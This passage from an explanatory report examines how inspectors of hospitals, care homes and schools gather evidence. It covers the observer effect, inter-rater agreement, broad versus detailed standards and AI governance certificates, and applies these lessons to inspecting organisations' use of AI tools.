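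The trial also couldn't measure the effect that Barnett and colleagues suspected, because staff in both groups knew that surveyors were present once the visit had begun. Handwashing studies can compare how staff behave when they know they are being watched and when they don't, because researchers can secretly count how often staff clean their hands.

### Clean hands while somebody is watching

Wu, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation*, used open and hidden observers in a Taiwanese hospital. The Hawthorne effect is people's tendency to change their behaviour when they know someone is observing them. The hidden observers were mostly medical students, who memorised what they saw on their rounds and wrote it down soon afterwards. The researchers matched 3,047 pairs of observations by occupation, department, place and time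 of day.

| Cleaned their hands when they should have | Open observers | Hidden observers |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 78% | 55% |
| Nurses | 84% | 54% |
| Physicians | 68% | 57% |
| Intensive care | 81% | 69% |
| Outpatient clinics | 65% | 24% |

Nurses seemed much better than physicians when observed openly, but were slightly worse when observed secretly. An inspector who relied on the open figures would have sent the wrong people for training. The outpatient figures come from only 133 pairs, so the very large gap there is less certain.

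In a more recent study, *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations*, Rahe, Exner and Kruse (2026) used dispensers that recorded each use over Wi-Fi in a German intensive-care unit. A trained student watched staff openly on ten mornings and found that they cleaned their hands on 70 per cent of the occasions when they should have. By comparing the dispenser records with those from mornings without an observer, the researchers estimated that the usual figure was 53 per cent. It may be as low as about 47 per cent, because they applied a reduction of 24 per cent, while the averages they report are a third lower without the observer (2.6 uses per patient per hour, compared with 3.9).

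Dispenser use dropped back as soon as the student left. Staff evidently knew what to do, so more training probably wouldn't have helped much. The observer's status seemed to matter too, because a well-known hygiene specialist had recorded 80 to 85 per cent in the same unit over the years. An inspector who can close the building may well have an even larger effect.

Staff also warn one another. In *Evaluation of Barriers to Audit-and-Feedback Programs That Used Direct Observation*, an infection-control worker describes a nurse getting up to tell colleagues in a patient's room that observers were outside and they should wash their hands.

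Like cleaning your hands, reading an AI draft before signing it is quick, repetitive and easy to skip, usually with no visible consequence. An inspector who watches a carer read three drafts attentively has probably learned that the carer can check a note, but not much about what the carer does at the end of a night shift. This is an inference, because no study here measured AI use.

### Records from before the visit

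Norwegian inspectors avoided much of this problem when they examined how 24 hospitals treated sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection in which delay can kill, between 2016 and 2018. Although hospitals had two to six months' notice to prepare, the inspectors measured care from patients' records, including records from before the national campaign was announced. They also included consecutive patients who met the criteria, so hospitals couldn't pick their best cases.

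Husabø, Nilsen and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of external inspections on sepsis detection and treatment*, used these records to find out whether the inspections had improved care. They used a stepped-wedge design, in which every group receives the intervention but the order is random, so hospitals still waiting for an inspection can serve as a comparison. Inspectors collected records from four periods for each hospital:

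1. before the campaign was announced;
2. just before the visit;
3. eight months after it;
4. fourteen months after it.

Care improved after the inspections. The odds that a patient received antibiotics within an hour were 2.16 times as high as before. If half of the patients had received them in time before, about 68 per cent would have afterwards. Patients were also more likely to see a doctor in time, to have a full set of vital signs and a blood lactate test within the hour, and to receive adequate observation.

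The researchers pooled the records from eight and fourteen months, so the results show that care was better over that period as a whole, but not whether the improvement was fading by the second check or what happened after it. Hospitals also knew that inspectors would check the records again, which probably helped keep managers' attention on sepsis.

Deaths within 30 days fell from 11.1 to 10.5 per cent, but the fall was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for changes over time, so they couldn't attribute it to the inspections. Better record-keeping might explain some of the apparent improvement in care, although the researchers checked this and thought it unlikely. The quality of the handover when patients left the emergency department, which inspectors hadn't stressed, seemed to get slightly worse.

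An inspector could use the same sampling method without the statistics. She might ask a care home for the first 30 AI-assisted notes from a week two months ago and the first 30 from last week. If staff corrected medication errors only in last week's notes, they may have started checking when they heard about the visit. Checking is still an improvement, but she should ask how the manager will keep it going.

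### What visitors missed at Whorlton Hall

Whorlton Hall was a private hospital in County Durham for people with learning disabilities and complex needs. In 2019 the BBC programme Panorama showed staff taunting, intimidating and restraining patients. The hospital closed, and in April 2023 a court found four support workers guilty of ill-treatment, according to the Challenging Behaviour Foundation's *Whorlton Hall trial concludes* (2023).

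Inspectors had been there several times. The CQC's *Cygnet Whorlton Hall* gives the history:

- September 2017: the CQC rated the hospital good overall and good on all five of its main questions.
- March 2018: inspectors came unannounced after whistleblowers raised concerns about staffing, safety and culture. They found poor training and supervision, and staff working excessive hours, in some cases 24-hour shifts. They didn't change the rating.
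- July 2018: another unannounced visit, to monitor use of the Mental Health Act, reported no issues.
- 2019: after Panorama, the CQC rated the hospital inadequate. Staff had used physical restraint 1,348 times in the year before this inspection, or nearly four times a day.

Even in 2019, the hospital's care plans alone would have given a good impression of it. Inspectors described them as personalised and holistic, but also found staff who weren't following them, for example by neglecting the communication aids a patient needed.

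An earlier CQC inspection, in 2015, had found too few staff, too little training and a failure to follow care plans, but the CQC never published the report. According to BBC News' *Whorlton Hall abuse*, the next report rated the hospital good. An independent review by David Noble found that the CQC had been wrong not to publish, but also that there was no evidence of abuse at that time.

The CQC asked Glynis Murphy, a clinical psychologist, whether it could have recognised the abuse sooner. Her first review found that the CQC had followed its procedures, so better compliance with them would not have solved the problem. According to the CQC (2020), she recommended more unannounced visits and more evening and weekend visits. She wanted inspectors to have clearer data about each service, prioritise what patients and families said, respond better to whistleblowers, and adapt the inspection when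 information suggested a service was in trouble. She also said the CQC should stop registering isolated or unsuitable services.

The Challenging Behaviour Foundation's *CQC Releases Independent Review into Whorlton Hall by Prof. Glynis Murphy* lists three changes that Murphy thought might have made it possible to detect the abuse: in-depth interviews with patients and families, CCTV, and interviews with short-term staff who had already left. Former staff have less to fear from the manager, and temporary workers may notice things that permanent staff have come to see as normal.

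Her second report, which the CQC (2020) published later that year, went further and recommended that a service should not be rated good or outstanding if it often restrains or isolates people or can't show how it supports whistleblowers. Murphy also recommended guidelines on when to use open or hidden surveillance, and trials of two tools, one for assessing the culture of a group home and one for residents' quality of life. The CQC has since developed a quality of life tool for examining whether staff deliver care plans in practice.

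Misuse of an AI tool is usually far less serious than this, but the same sources should help. An agency carer who worked at a home for three weeks in the summer can say whether permanent staff told her to sign the AI notes without reading them. The carer won't be in the building on the day of the visit, so the inspector has to ask the agency for her number.

### What a provider can change for a day

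A manager who wants an inspector to think well of an AI tool can easily put her most careful carer on the morning shift, ask everyone to read each draft aloud, or tell staff to keep their personal chatbots out of sight. If the tool causes problems, she can have everyone write by hand until the inspector leaves.

Evidence of what happened in September is much harder to change because it is in several places. The developer will often have its own record of who used the tool and when, the supplier's bill may show how much the home used it, and the notes are already in residents' files. This does not apply to chatbots on private phones.

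Logs can also show the effect of the visit, as the German dispensers did. Suppose carers normally approve about 60 drafts on a Tuesday, typically signing each one six seconds after opening it. On the Tuesday of the inspection, they approve 15 and take 50 seconds over each. The inspector has then seen a day that was far from typical. She can ask why, since there could be an innocent reason, such as a broken tablet.

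Some tools delete recordings or drafts after a few days, so an inspector who announces a visit should ask the provider, when she gives notice, to keep everything it has. She should name the dates she wants only when she arrives. An announced visit may then work nearly as well as a surprise visit for reading old records, but surprise visits in the evening are still better for watching people work.

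### Tracing one triage decision

Inspectors can apply the tracer method to a single AI-assisted decision. Suppose a GP practice uses an AI tool to sort patients' online requests into "today", "this week" and "routine". A receptionist can accept or change each category. Under the practice's policy, a member of the team reviews every request.

The inspector, a former nurse, visits in November. She asks for all the requests from the first full week of October, before the practice knew she was coming, and for a list of the patients who went into hospital within a fortnight of making one. She chooses a 67-year-old woman and follows that patient's request from the beginning.

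| Step | What the inspector finds | What she asks |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's message | On Tuesday 6 October at 08:12, the patient wrote "very tired" in the box for her main problem. Under "anything else", she mentioned a swollen leg since a flight and breathlessness on the stairs | What did she write, in her own words? |
| The tool's input | The log contains only the first box | Did the tool receive everything? Who would notice if it hadn't? |
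| The tool's output | "Routine", with the summary "tiredness" | What does "routine" mean here, and did the developer intend the tool for this? |
| The human check | A receptionist accepted the category at 08:31 | What was on your screen? When would you change a category, and whom could you ask? |
| The action | The practice texted her an appointment for 20 October | Did the text say what to do if she got worse? |
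| The outcome | On Friday an ambulance took her to hospital with a blood clot in her lung. She recovered | When did the practice find out, and who read the hospital's letter? |
| The response | A GP filed the letter. Nobody connected it with the online request | What has the practice changed since? |

A swollen leg after a flight and breathlessness should together worry any nurse. The tool never received that information, and "routine" may have been a reasonable category for a message about tiredness alone. The tool might have passed if the inspector had tested it by typing all the symptoms into its main box.

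The receptionist reviewed the request, so the practice followed its policy. But her screen showed the tool's summary, and she would have had to click on it to see the second box. She says she clicks when a summary looks odd, and "tiredness" didn't. It would be unfair to treat this mainly as her mistake.

The inspector then rings the patient, with her agreement. The patient says she phoned the practice on Wednesday to mention her leg again, and somebody told her she already had an appointment. That call isn't in the record, so without this conversation the inspector wouldn't have known that the practice had a second chance to catch the error, one that had nothing to do with AI.

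One case can't show how often this happens, especially as the inspector chose it because it ended badly. She reads the next 30 requests in which the patient filled in the second box. In four, that box contains something that should have led to an earlier appointment. Three of those patients came to no harm, and one had gone to a walk-in centre instead. The true proportion could be well above or below four in 30, but the practice still needs to fix the problem this week.

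Knowing the outcome makes warning signs look more obvious than they were. To guard against this, the inspector can give a GP from another practice ten of the requests, with the outcomes removed, and ask how soon each patient needed to be seen. If that GP also marks the October request as urgent, the judgement doesn't depend on hindsight.

On the day of the visit, a doctor sits beside the receptionist and reads every request in full. When the inspector asks whether he always does this, he says he usually does. The triage system shows his login on two mornings in October, neither of which was the sixth.

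## Do inspectors agree, and does expertise matter?

The inspector who traced the October request had been a nurse, so she knew what a swollen leg after a flight might mean. A colleague from a different background might have read the same message and moved on. A judgement that depends on which inspector visits is unfair to the provider and of little use to patients. Ofsted has tested how often its inspectors agree, and researchers in Australia and the United States have done the same for nursing homes. These studies show what helps inspectors agree, though none of them concerned AI.

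### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two inspectors separately visit the same 100 care homes to judge whether staff check AI-written notes properly, and they agree on 84. How impressive that is depends on how many homes each inspector passes.

| | Inspectors pass most homes | Inspectors pass half the homes |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass the home | 82 | 42 |
| Both fail it | 2 | 42 |
| Only the first passes it | 8 | 8 |
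| Only the second passes it | 8 | 8 |
| Agreement | 84% | 84% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 82% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.11 | 0.68 |

In the middle column, each inspector passes 90 homes. If they picked those 90 at random, both would pass 81 per cent of homes (0.9 × 0.9) and both would fail 1 per cent, so they would agree on 82 per cent without looking at anything. Kappa measures how much of the remaining agreement they achieve:

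kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.84 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.11. In the right-hand column it is (0.84 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50), or 0.68. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

Ofsted calls a kappa between 0.2 and 0.4 fair, between 0.4 and 0.6 moderate, and between 0.6 and 0.8 substantial. These labels are only a convention. Moderate agreement might be enough to decide which notes to read next, but not to close a home.

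### Two inspectors in the same school

In Ofsted's *Do two inspectors inspecting the same school make consistent decisions?* (2017), two inspectors visited each school on the same day and worked separately. These were short inspections, which start from the assumption that a school rated good is still good. The inspector confirms this, or calls for a full inspection if the school may have become outstanding or she needs more evidence that it is still good.

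The two inspectors agreed in 22 of 24 schools. In one of the remaining two, the first inspector thought the school was still good and the second thought it might be outstanding. In the other, both wanted a full inspection, but for opposite reasons. Full inspections then rated both schools good. Ofsted reports a weighted kappa of 0.795, which counts a disagreement more heavily the further apart the two verdicts are. Unweighted kappa would be about 0.85.

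The study has some serious weaknesses:

- Ofsted wanted about 80 inspections and got 24. With so few, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 73 to 99 per cent.
- All the schools were good primary schools with 250 to 500 pupils, and head teachers could opt out. Only permanent inspectors took part, although Ofsted also uses many freelance ones.
- Both inspectors sat through the same opening meeting with the head teacher, in which only the lead inspector asked questions.
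- Independent observers attended four of the inspections. At one, they saw the pair carry out activities together and discuss whether to call for a full inspection.

The verdicts were also rather coarse. In eight schools, both inspectors wanted more evidence that the school was still good. Full inspections rated two of the eight good, three as requiring improvement and three inadequate. The study can't show whether the two inspectors would have agreed on each school's rating.

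Ofsted warns against generalising from these results. Pearson (2023), in *Chasing rainbows?*, argues that Ofsted's studies as a whole don't provide enough evidence for its claims that inspections are reliable.

The inspectors' notes from during the day may be more useful than the headline figure. In 20 schools, both inspectors had recorded a provisional view by mid-morning. They disagreed in five of these schools, but three of the five pairs agreed by the end. At one school, the deputy head did most of the talking in the opening meeting, and the lead inspector thought this might be a sign of weak leadership until she walked round the school. Ofsted concluded that inspectors don't agree consistently based on a meeting with leaders, and that they need several kinds of evidence. An inspector who asks only the head teacher about the school's AI is in much the same position as these inspectors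 were at mid-morning.

### What the workbook study shows about expertise

Ofsted's *Workbook scrutiny* (2019) is the most frequently cited study on expertise. Nine permanent inspectors spent a day in an Ofsted office with pupils' exercise books from three schools. They scored the books from 1 to 5 on four things: whether the work built on earlier learning, how broad and deep it was, how much progress pupils made, and whether pupils practised what they knew. Each inspector looked at books in their own subject and in at least one other.

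All nine were confident in their scores for their own subject, and six were confident outside it. The gap was smaller when Ofsted asked how easy it was to reach a judgement. Six found it easy in their own subject and five outside it.

Agreement between Ofsted inspectors was moderate at best. Richmond reports in *Ofsted’s worrying reliability findings won’t comfort heads who get ‘the call’* that no overall kappa was above 0.5 and the lowest was 0.38. For secondary schools alone, kappa was 0.59 for breadth and depth but only 0.21 to 0.32 for the other three indicators.

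Ofsted suggested that in secondary schools, where the content is harder, inspectors without the relevant subject knowledge struggled to agree with specialists. That is plausible, but the study didn't test it by comparing pairs of specialists with pairs that included a non-specialist. The published figures pool all the pairs. The secondary sample was also small, with four mathematics books and none for French. Older pupils' work may also be harder to judge, even for specialists.

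The press was less careful. Allen-Kinross reported in *Ofsted*, a Schools Week news story, that inspectors without subject expertise struggle to assess lessons and workbooks reliably in secondary schools. A few months later, a Schools Week article about inspectors reviewing subjects outside their expertise repeated this as an established finding.

The study shows that some inspectors felt less confident outside their subject, and that inspectors agreed less about secondary books than about primary ones. It doesn't show that the lower confidence caused the lower agreement.

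The inspectors also wanted clearer definitions of words such as "some", "considerable" and "adequate". Guidance on AI uses many similar words. Two inspectors who both know that staff need "sufficient" training could easily disagree about whether an hour online is enough.

### Lessons in schools and colleges

Ofsted published a larger study at the same time, *How valid and reliable is the use of lesson observation* (2019). Pairs of observers sat in the same lesson and scored it separately on 18 indicators, from the teacher's subject knowledge to pupils' behaviour. They also gave overall scores for curriculum, teaching and behaviour. Ten inspectors and four Ofsted researchers made 346 paired observations in 22 schools and 15 colleges.

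| Kappa for the overall scores | Curriculum | Teaching | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary schools | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Secondary schools | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| All schools | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Colleges | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Schools, two inspectors | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Schools, an inspector and a researcher | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.53 |

The last two rows are some evidence that inspection experience helps. Richmond took the final row to show what happens when a permanent inspector works with a less experienced one, but the second observer was a researcher. In colleges the pattern ran the other way. For curriculum, Ofsted's *Inter-rater reliability statistics from individual lesson visits by HMI and non-HMI pairs* (2019) reports a kappa of 0.19 for pairs of inspectors and 0.48 for mixed pairs. The mixed figure comes from only 20 observations and may be due to chance, but the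 0.19 shows that experience didn't guarantee agreement.

Subject knowledge may explain part of the gap between schools and colleges, because observers agreed less when the teaching was more specialised. When they scored how well teachers used their subject expertise, kappa was 0.69 in primary schools, 0.54 in secondary schools and 0.32 in colleges (Ofsted, *Inter-rater reliability statistics from individual lesson visits by provider phase*, 2019).

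But they also disagreed about behaviour in colleges, which takes no technical knowledge to judge. When observers combined several lessons into a verdict on a whole department, kappa for behaviour was 0.70 in primary schools and 0.15 in colleges, according to Ofsted's *Inter-rater reliability statistics at the level of the subject by department* (2019). Ofsted attributes the gap to greater variation in what counts as good behaviour in colleges. Students learning to perm hair in a training salon should not behave like students in an A-level French class. The disagreement seems to have come from the lack of a shared idea of what to look for, rather than a lack of technical knowledge.

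Some of the disagreement looks fixable. In schools, agreement on behaviour (kappa) was 0.55 for visits of up to 20 minutes and 0.75 for longer ones. It was also higher in the afternoon than in the morning, probably because observers were getting used to the scoring. They had received only one day of training, and they complained that 18 indicators were too many to keep in mind. Ofsted chose eight of the indicators to develop further.

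### Differences in real inspections

People who know they are being studied may be more careful than usual. Independent researchers have since analysed the records of 35,751 ordinary English school inspections, led by 1,376 inspectors between 2011 and 2019.

Permanent inspectors were harsher than freelance ones, rating 9 per cent of primary schools inadequate compared with 4 per cent for freelancers. This is partly because Ofsted sends its permanent staff to weaker schools. But after the researchers allowed for exam results, pupils' backgrounds, absences and previous ratings, the odds of a lower grade were still about 50 per cent higher with a permanent inspector in charge. Women were also slightly harsher than men in primary schools, though not in secondary schools.

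These differences can add up. The researchers' model predicted a 9.0 per cent chance of an inadequate rating for a primary school if a female permanent inspector visited with one colleague, and 4.5 per cent if a male freelancer came alone. They couldn't rule out that Ofsted had assigned inspectors to schools for reasons missing from the records, so some of this gap may reflect differences between the schools.

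The researchers found no clear link between the grades lead inspectors gave and either their experience or whether they specialised in primary or secondary schools. That doesn't prove expertise is useless, because the analysis measured how harsh inspectors were on average. A specialist and a non-specialist could each fail one school in 20, but not the same ones.

### Thirty-one standards or five hundred

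Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995), in *The Politics of Legalism*, found reason to think that giving inspectors more precise rules when they disagree can make matters worse.

In 1987 Australia began inspecting nursing homes against 31 broad standards. One required staff to respect residents' dignity, and another called for a homelike environment. Braithwaite and Braithwaite were at first rather embarrassed by these standards and assumed inspectors could never apply them consistently.

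Their team tested this in a sample of 50 homes. An official team of two or three inspectors visited each home as usual, while an experienced nurse inspected it alone at the same time. The nurse and the official team did not discuss the standards during the visit, and rated each one as met, needing action or needing urgent action. The reliability coefficient for the total score on all 31 standards was 0.93, where 1 means perfect consistency, and it rose to 0.96 after they compared notes. Even on the standard for a homelike environment, they gave the same rating in 88 per cent of homes before conferring.

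American inspectors had far more detailed instructions. By 1986 there were more than 500 federal standards, and many states added their own. Yet the American studies that Braithwaite and Braithwaite reviewed mostly found much less agreement:

| Place | What happened | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | Federal inspectors visited 20 homes about a month after state inspectors | Both cited 8% of 437 deficiencies |
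| Tennessee | A second state team visited 21 homes after a one-day gap | It repeated 25% of the first team's citations |
| New York and Massachusetts | Two teams visited 13 homes at the same time | Both cited 58% of deficiencies |

The delay doesn't fully explain the poor results in Wisconsin and Tennessee. Homes had time to fix problems before the second visit, so the second team should have found fewer, but in Tennessee it found twice as many.

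### Why more rules might mean less agreement

Braithwaite and Braithwaite watched 59 inspections in Australia and 44 in the United States. American inspectors couldn't remember hundreds of rules, so they noticed a problem first and then looked for a rule to fit it. One inspector said they used about a tenth of the state rules repeatedly and most of the others never. Two teams could therefore see the same neglected resident and cite different rules, or one team could cite three rules and the other none. The team leader then marked the remaining rules as "met", often without anyone having checked them.

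Australian teams had few enough standards to discuss them one by one. For each, they listed the good and bad points they had seen, and they had to collect more evidence if they had too little. They couldn't skip this step, because they then had to explain every rating to the home's managers.

Detailed instructions on how to gather evidence caused similar trouble. In a New York study, inspectors were supposed to judge from the chart whether a resident's pressure sore was healing. One inspector watched staff treat the sore and found it was getting worse. The evaluators counted this as a mistake because she had done more than the instructions required. Managers liked such instructions because they could prepare for them. For example, if inspectors counted how many residents attended activities, a home could wheel in sleeping residents to raise the count.

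Braithwaite and Braithwaite also argue that asking residents helps inspectors agree. Two inspectors may never agree on what nice food is, but they can agree on whether a home's residents like the food they get.

Their last criticism is of random sampling, which American inspectors had to use until 1990. The inspectors often cheated by slipping in a resident who looked neglected, or one whose many problems would satisfy several requirements at once. Four nurses once spent 37 minutes debating whether group therapy counted as physical therapy for the sample. The criticism probably applies only to complicated sampling, since inspectors could read the first 30 AI-written notes from a given week without such a debate.

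### How far the comparison holds

The 0.93 and 8 per cent figures aren't directly comparable because they measure different things. The Australian figure compares total scores, and two teams can reach the same total for different reasons. If one team fails a home on food, privacy and fire safety, and the other fails it on pain relief, restraints and activities, both give it 28 out of 31 even though they found different problems.

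The American figure leaves out every rule that both teams thought the home had met. In Wisconsin the teams disagreed on about 20 citations per home. If there were 500 rules, they would have agreed on the other 480, or 96 per cent. That percentage overstates their agreement, because most of it was about rules that inspectors rarely cite. If both teams cited equally often, kappa would be roughly 0.13, which is still very poor.

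The Australians' agreement on individual standards is therefore better evidence than the 0.93. Fewer than half the homes met 12 of the 31 standards, so the agreement didn't come mainly from two inspectors passing everything.

Other differences between the studies make the comparison less certain. The Australian raters were senior nurses who visited at the same time as the official team. When American teams visited together, they agreed much more often than in Wisconsin or Tennessee, even with detailed rules. Nearly all Australian directors of nursing had taken a course on the new standards, so homes and inspectors may have shared an understanding that had little to do with the number of standards. The Australian study covered two states but didn't test whether inspectors from one would agree with inspectors from the other, and Braithwaite and Braithwaite suspected they wouldn't.

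More rules also give inspectors more ways to file the same problem differently. Braithwaite and Braithwaite accept that this explains some of the disagreement, but point out that it doesn't help a home that gets three citations where its neighbour got one. They admit that their hypothesis "may simply not be true", since all the studies were small and flawed.

One result from Wisconsin does support them without relying on a comparison between countries. When pairs of nursing-home professionals rated homes on just 11 criteria, their ratings had a reliability coefficient of 0.78. Ofsted's observers found 18 indicators too many, which also fits the theory. But they said some structure helped them focus, so having some criteria is presumably better than having none.

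### Writing questions about AI

This evidence suggests that a few broad questions, discussed as a team, would work better for inspecting AI use than a long technical checklist. This is an inference, because nobody in these studies inspected software.

Suppose two inspectors have a day to check a care home's AI note-taking tool against a list of 120 items, including whether the home has recorded the model version, measured bias and monitored changes in accuracy. One used to be a pharmacist, so she looks closely at the items on medication. The other cares most about consent. They tick most of the remaining items because the manager has a document with the right title. Another pair of inspectors would probably look closely at different items.

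Now suppose the team has to answer only a few questions, such as how the home finds out when a note is wrong and whether residents get the care that the notes describe. The inspectors list the evidence for and against on each question. If one inspector has only the manager's word for something, the other is likely to notice while there is still time to ask a night carer.

The results from colleges suggest that broad questions fail when inspectors don't share an idea of what good looks like. Most former nurses would agree that a note shouldn't record a drink nobody gave, but they might well disagree about how much a chatbot should help a student with an essay. Ofsted says it lacks the evidence to define good use of AI. On questions like that, agreement will probably be closer to 0.3 than to 0.6 until inspectors have discussed plenty of real examples.

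Inspectors also need to understand the work the AI is doing. A former history teacher can tell whether an AI tool's feedback on an essay about the Corn Laws is sensible. If the tool marks organic chemistry, she may be able to tell only that the feedback is polite and well organised. A machine-learning engineer who has forgotten her school chemistry would do no better. An inspectorate could send a chemist, or ask one to look at ten pieces of marked work afterwards.

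Specialists also tend to find problems in their own field. An American nursing-home administrator told Braithwaite and Braithwaite that reports listed nursing deficiencies when the inspection team included a nurse, and pharmacy deficiencies when it included a pharmacist. A team with a data scientist would probably produce more findings about data. Some would be valuable, but the inspectorate shouldn't assume data was the home's biggest problem.

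### The case for detailed rules

American politicians, care companies, residents' groups and lawyers all wanted narrower standards, for sensible reasons. A court can easily decide whether a hospital kept its AI logs for six months. It would have more trouble deciding whether staff checked outputs "meaningfully", and a hospital with a good lawyer could prolong a dispute over what that word means. Residents' groups feared that regulators could never enforce vague standards against the worst homes.

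Precise rules also tell a provider in advance what it has to do. Australian companies complained that they served the same food in two nursing homes and got different ratings. Braithwaite and Braithwaite saw no inconsistency, because the residents of one home liked the food and those of the other didn't. Two schools could use the same AI tutor with the same settings and get different verdicts, because only one had noticed that pupils were copying out the tutor's answers. Both verdicts could be right, but the school that missed the copying could reasonably object that nobody had told it to check for this.

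A checklist can also help inspectors find problems that they would miss in a general conversation. A careful reader with a checklist should find several of the problems that New York's consumer department overlooked in bias audits.

Braithwaite and Braithwaite reply that detailed rules don't limit inspectors' discretion as much as people hope. An American inspector said she could record a problem under one rule to create a repeat violation, or under another where it would have no real consequences. They also argue that large companies can afford lawyers to find gaps in detailed rules. To keep inspections fair, they rely on making inspectors show their reasoning. When an Australian nursing home appealed, the review panel saw the inspection team's list of good and bad points for every standard.

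Inspectorates could reasonably use both precise rules and judgement to assess AI use. Precise rules suit questions of fact, such as whether a home has saved the original drafts and named somebody to deal with errors. Whether staff catch the errors that matter is still a matter of judgement, even if the question is split into 40 yes-or-no items.

### When inspectors agree on the wrong answer

In *The nuance of reliability studies*, an article for Ofsted, Finch (2019) points out that inspectors would agree more often if they asked a standard list of yes-or-no questions. Two inspectors who ask only whether a school has an AI policy will nearly always agree, but they will not learn whether teachers follow it.

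Broad standards can also lead inspectors to agree on a rating without showing that it is right. One Australian standard said that residents should keep control of their own money. Inspectors asked the home to explain its system, looked at the documents and asked residents whether they had any problems, and different inspectors reached the same rating. If one of them had audited every resident's account, she might have found that the home was stealing from some of them, and her correct rating would then have lowered agreement. American inspectors checked how staff gave out medicines and often found error rates of 10 per cent or more, while Australian inspectors consistently missed such problems on their first visit.

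Two inspectors can also agree because the same thing misled them both. Ofsted suspected that observers who liked a teacher's presentation also gave the curriculum higher scores. Fluent AI notes could mislead two inspectors in the same way. A third might check the notes against what she had seen in the lounge and rate the home's record-keeping as poor. An inspectorate that judged its staff by how often they agreed would wrongly send her for retraining.

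## Can inspectors rely on certificates?

A certificate could mislead two inspectors in the same way as fluent notes. But inspectors routinely rely on other people's certificates, mostly with good reason. A care-home inspector, for example, reads an engineer's report on the hoist that lifts residents out of bed instead of testing it herself. The report identifies the hoist, lists any defects and gives the date of the next examination. Certificates for AI are rarely so specific. Some cover the tool, some the company that made it and some the organisation that uses it.

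### Three certificates for one hospital

Take the hospital that used an adult fracture-finding tool on children, and whose night doctors stopped looking at the X-rays. It could honestly show an inspector all three of these:

| Certificate | What somebody examined | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of the tool by a product regulator | The developer's evidence for a stated use | Whether the hospital keeps to that use |
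| Certification of the developer under ISO/IEC 42001 | The developer's system for managing AI risks | How often this tool misses a fracture |
| Certification of the hospital's AI governance | Policies, responsibilities, monitoring and training | Whether tonight's doctors look at the images |

Product approval is the best evidence about the tool itself, because people with technical training have looked at how it performed. But it covers only the approved use, so approval for adults gives no assurance about using the tool on a seven-year-old. Problems can also arise when a hospital keeps to the approved use. Joint Commission and CHAI warn that fitting an approved tool into existing routines can disrupt them and cause errors.

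Approval of generative AI is less settled. In October 2026 the American Hospital Association was still sending the FDA recommendations on possible frameworks for medical devices that use it (AHA News, *AHA details recommendations to FDA on regulatory frameworks for GenAI-enabled medical devices*, 2026).

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits with which an organisation controls its AI. Certification companies, which are separate from the standards bodies that wrote it, audit organisations and issue the certificates. Each organisation chooses which of its activities the certificate covers, so an inspector can learn more from the scope statement than from the logo. The standard sets no maximum error rate. A developer could therefore measure and record its tool's errors,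 review them every quarter, and keep its certificate even if the tool made so many errors that a ward manager would refuse to use it.

Companies advertise these certificates. Net Health (2026), an American maker of software for healthcare providers, announced its own in June under a headline that calls ISO/IEC 42001 the international standard for responsible AI management. A clinic that uses the software could take the certificate as a sign that someone at Net Health is responsible for AI risks, but it would not show whether a particular output was right.

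### The Joint Commission's AI certificate

The Joint Commission launched its Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare certification on 1 June 2026. It had planned a certificate from the start of its partnership with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), announced a year earlier (Joint Commission, 2025). The two organisations published their joint guidance on 17 September 2025 (National Law Review, *Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI Release First-of-Its-Kind Guidance*, 2025). CHAI then worked with more than 100 healthcare organisations on playbooks that turn the guidance into practical controls (Healthcare Innovation, *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*).

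The certificate covers five areas. The examples come from the Joint Commission's officers and from Digital Health Insights' *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification* (2026):

- governance, such as written policies on which uses of AI the organisation permits and prohibits;
- data management, including protection against unauthorised access;
- risk and bias reduction, for which the organisation needs a plan;
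- monitoring of safety and effectiveness, with a register of AI products and a record of changes to them;
- transparency, education and training, both for staff and for patients.

The 2025 guidance also had a separate element on reporting AI safety events, without naming the hospital, to an independent body that can share the lessons. Such reporting is not in the title of any of the five areas, though reviewers may consider it under monitoring.

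The Joint Commission does not certify individual AI tools, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*. The law firm Hooper Lundy says the commission also doesn't certify appropriate use cases. So a hospital can't use the certificate to prove that its fracture tool is suitable for children.

The five areas mostly require a hospital to have something, such as a policy, a plan or a register. But in March 2026 the Joint Commission also launched certificates for maternity care and heart procedures that take account of patients' outcomes, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *15 Joint Commission moves in 2026* (2026). There are no agreed, comparable outcome measures for a hospital's use of AI, which is probably why the AI certificate includes none.

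### How the reviewers work

The first holder of the Joint Commission's AI certification is Hackensack Meridian Health, a network of 18 hospitals and hundreds of other sites in New Jersey. Its chief digital officer, Joel Klein, described the review in Digital Health Insights' *Hackensack Meridian earns first Joint Commission AI certification* (2026). The reviewer used tracers, as in a hospital inspection, but followed an AI tool instead of a patient. The reviewer picked a tool from the network's inventory and asked for its contract, the data used to evaluate it, the steps taken to introduce it and its risk assessment. The contract chosen was a long, complicated one with one of the network's biggest corporate partners.

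Reviewers then asked staff whether and how they used the tool. One emergency nurse said she treated the output as one more piece of information, like a white blood cell count. Klein has an interest in making the review sound thorough, but talking to staff is clearly better than reading policies. Many hospitals might find this check difficult, since only 27 per cent of clinicians in a Wolters Kluwer survey said they knew how their organisation was handling AI governance, according to Healthcare Dive's *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission’s responsible health AI certification* (2026).

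The method has two limits that an inspector can understand without technical knowledge. First, the reviewer chooses from a list the hospital wrote, so a tool left off the list can't be chosen. Second, the reviewer checks only a sample. If a network has 100 tools and manages ten of them badly, a reviewer who traces three at random will miss all ten about 73 per cent of the time. Even a careful review is therefore much better evidence that a hospital can manage a tool well than that it manages all of them well.

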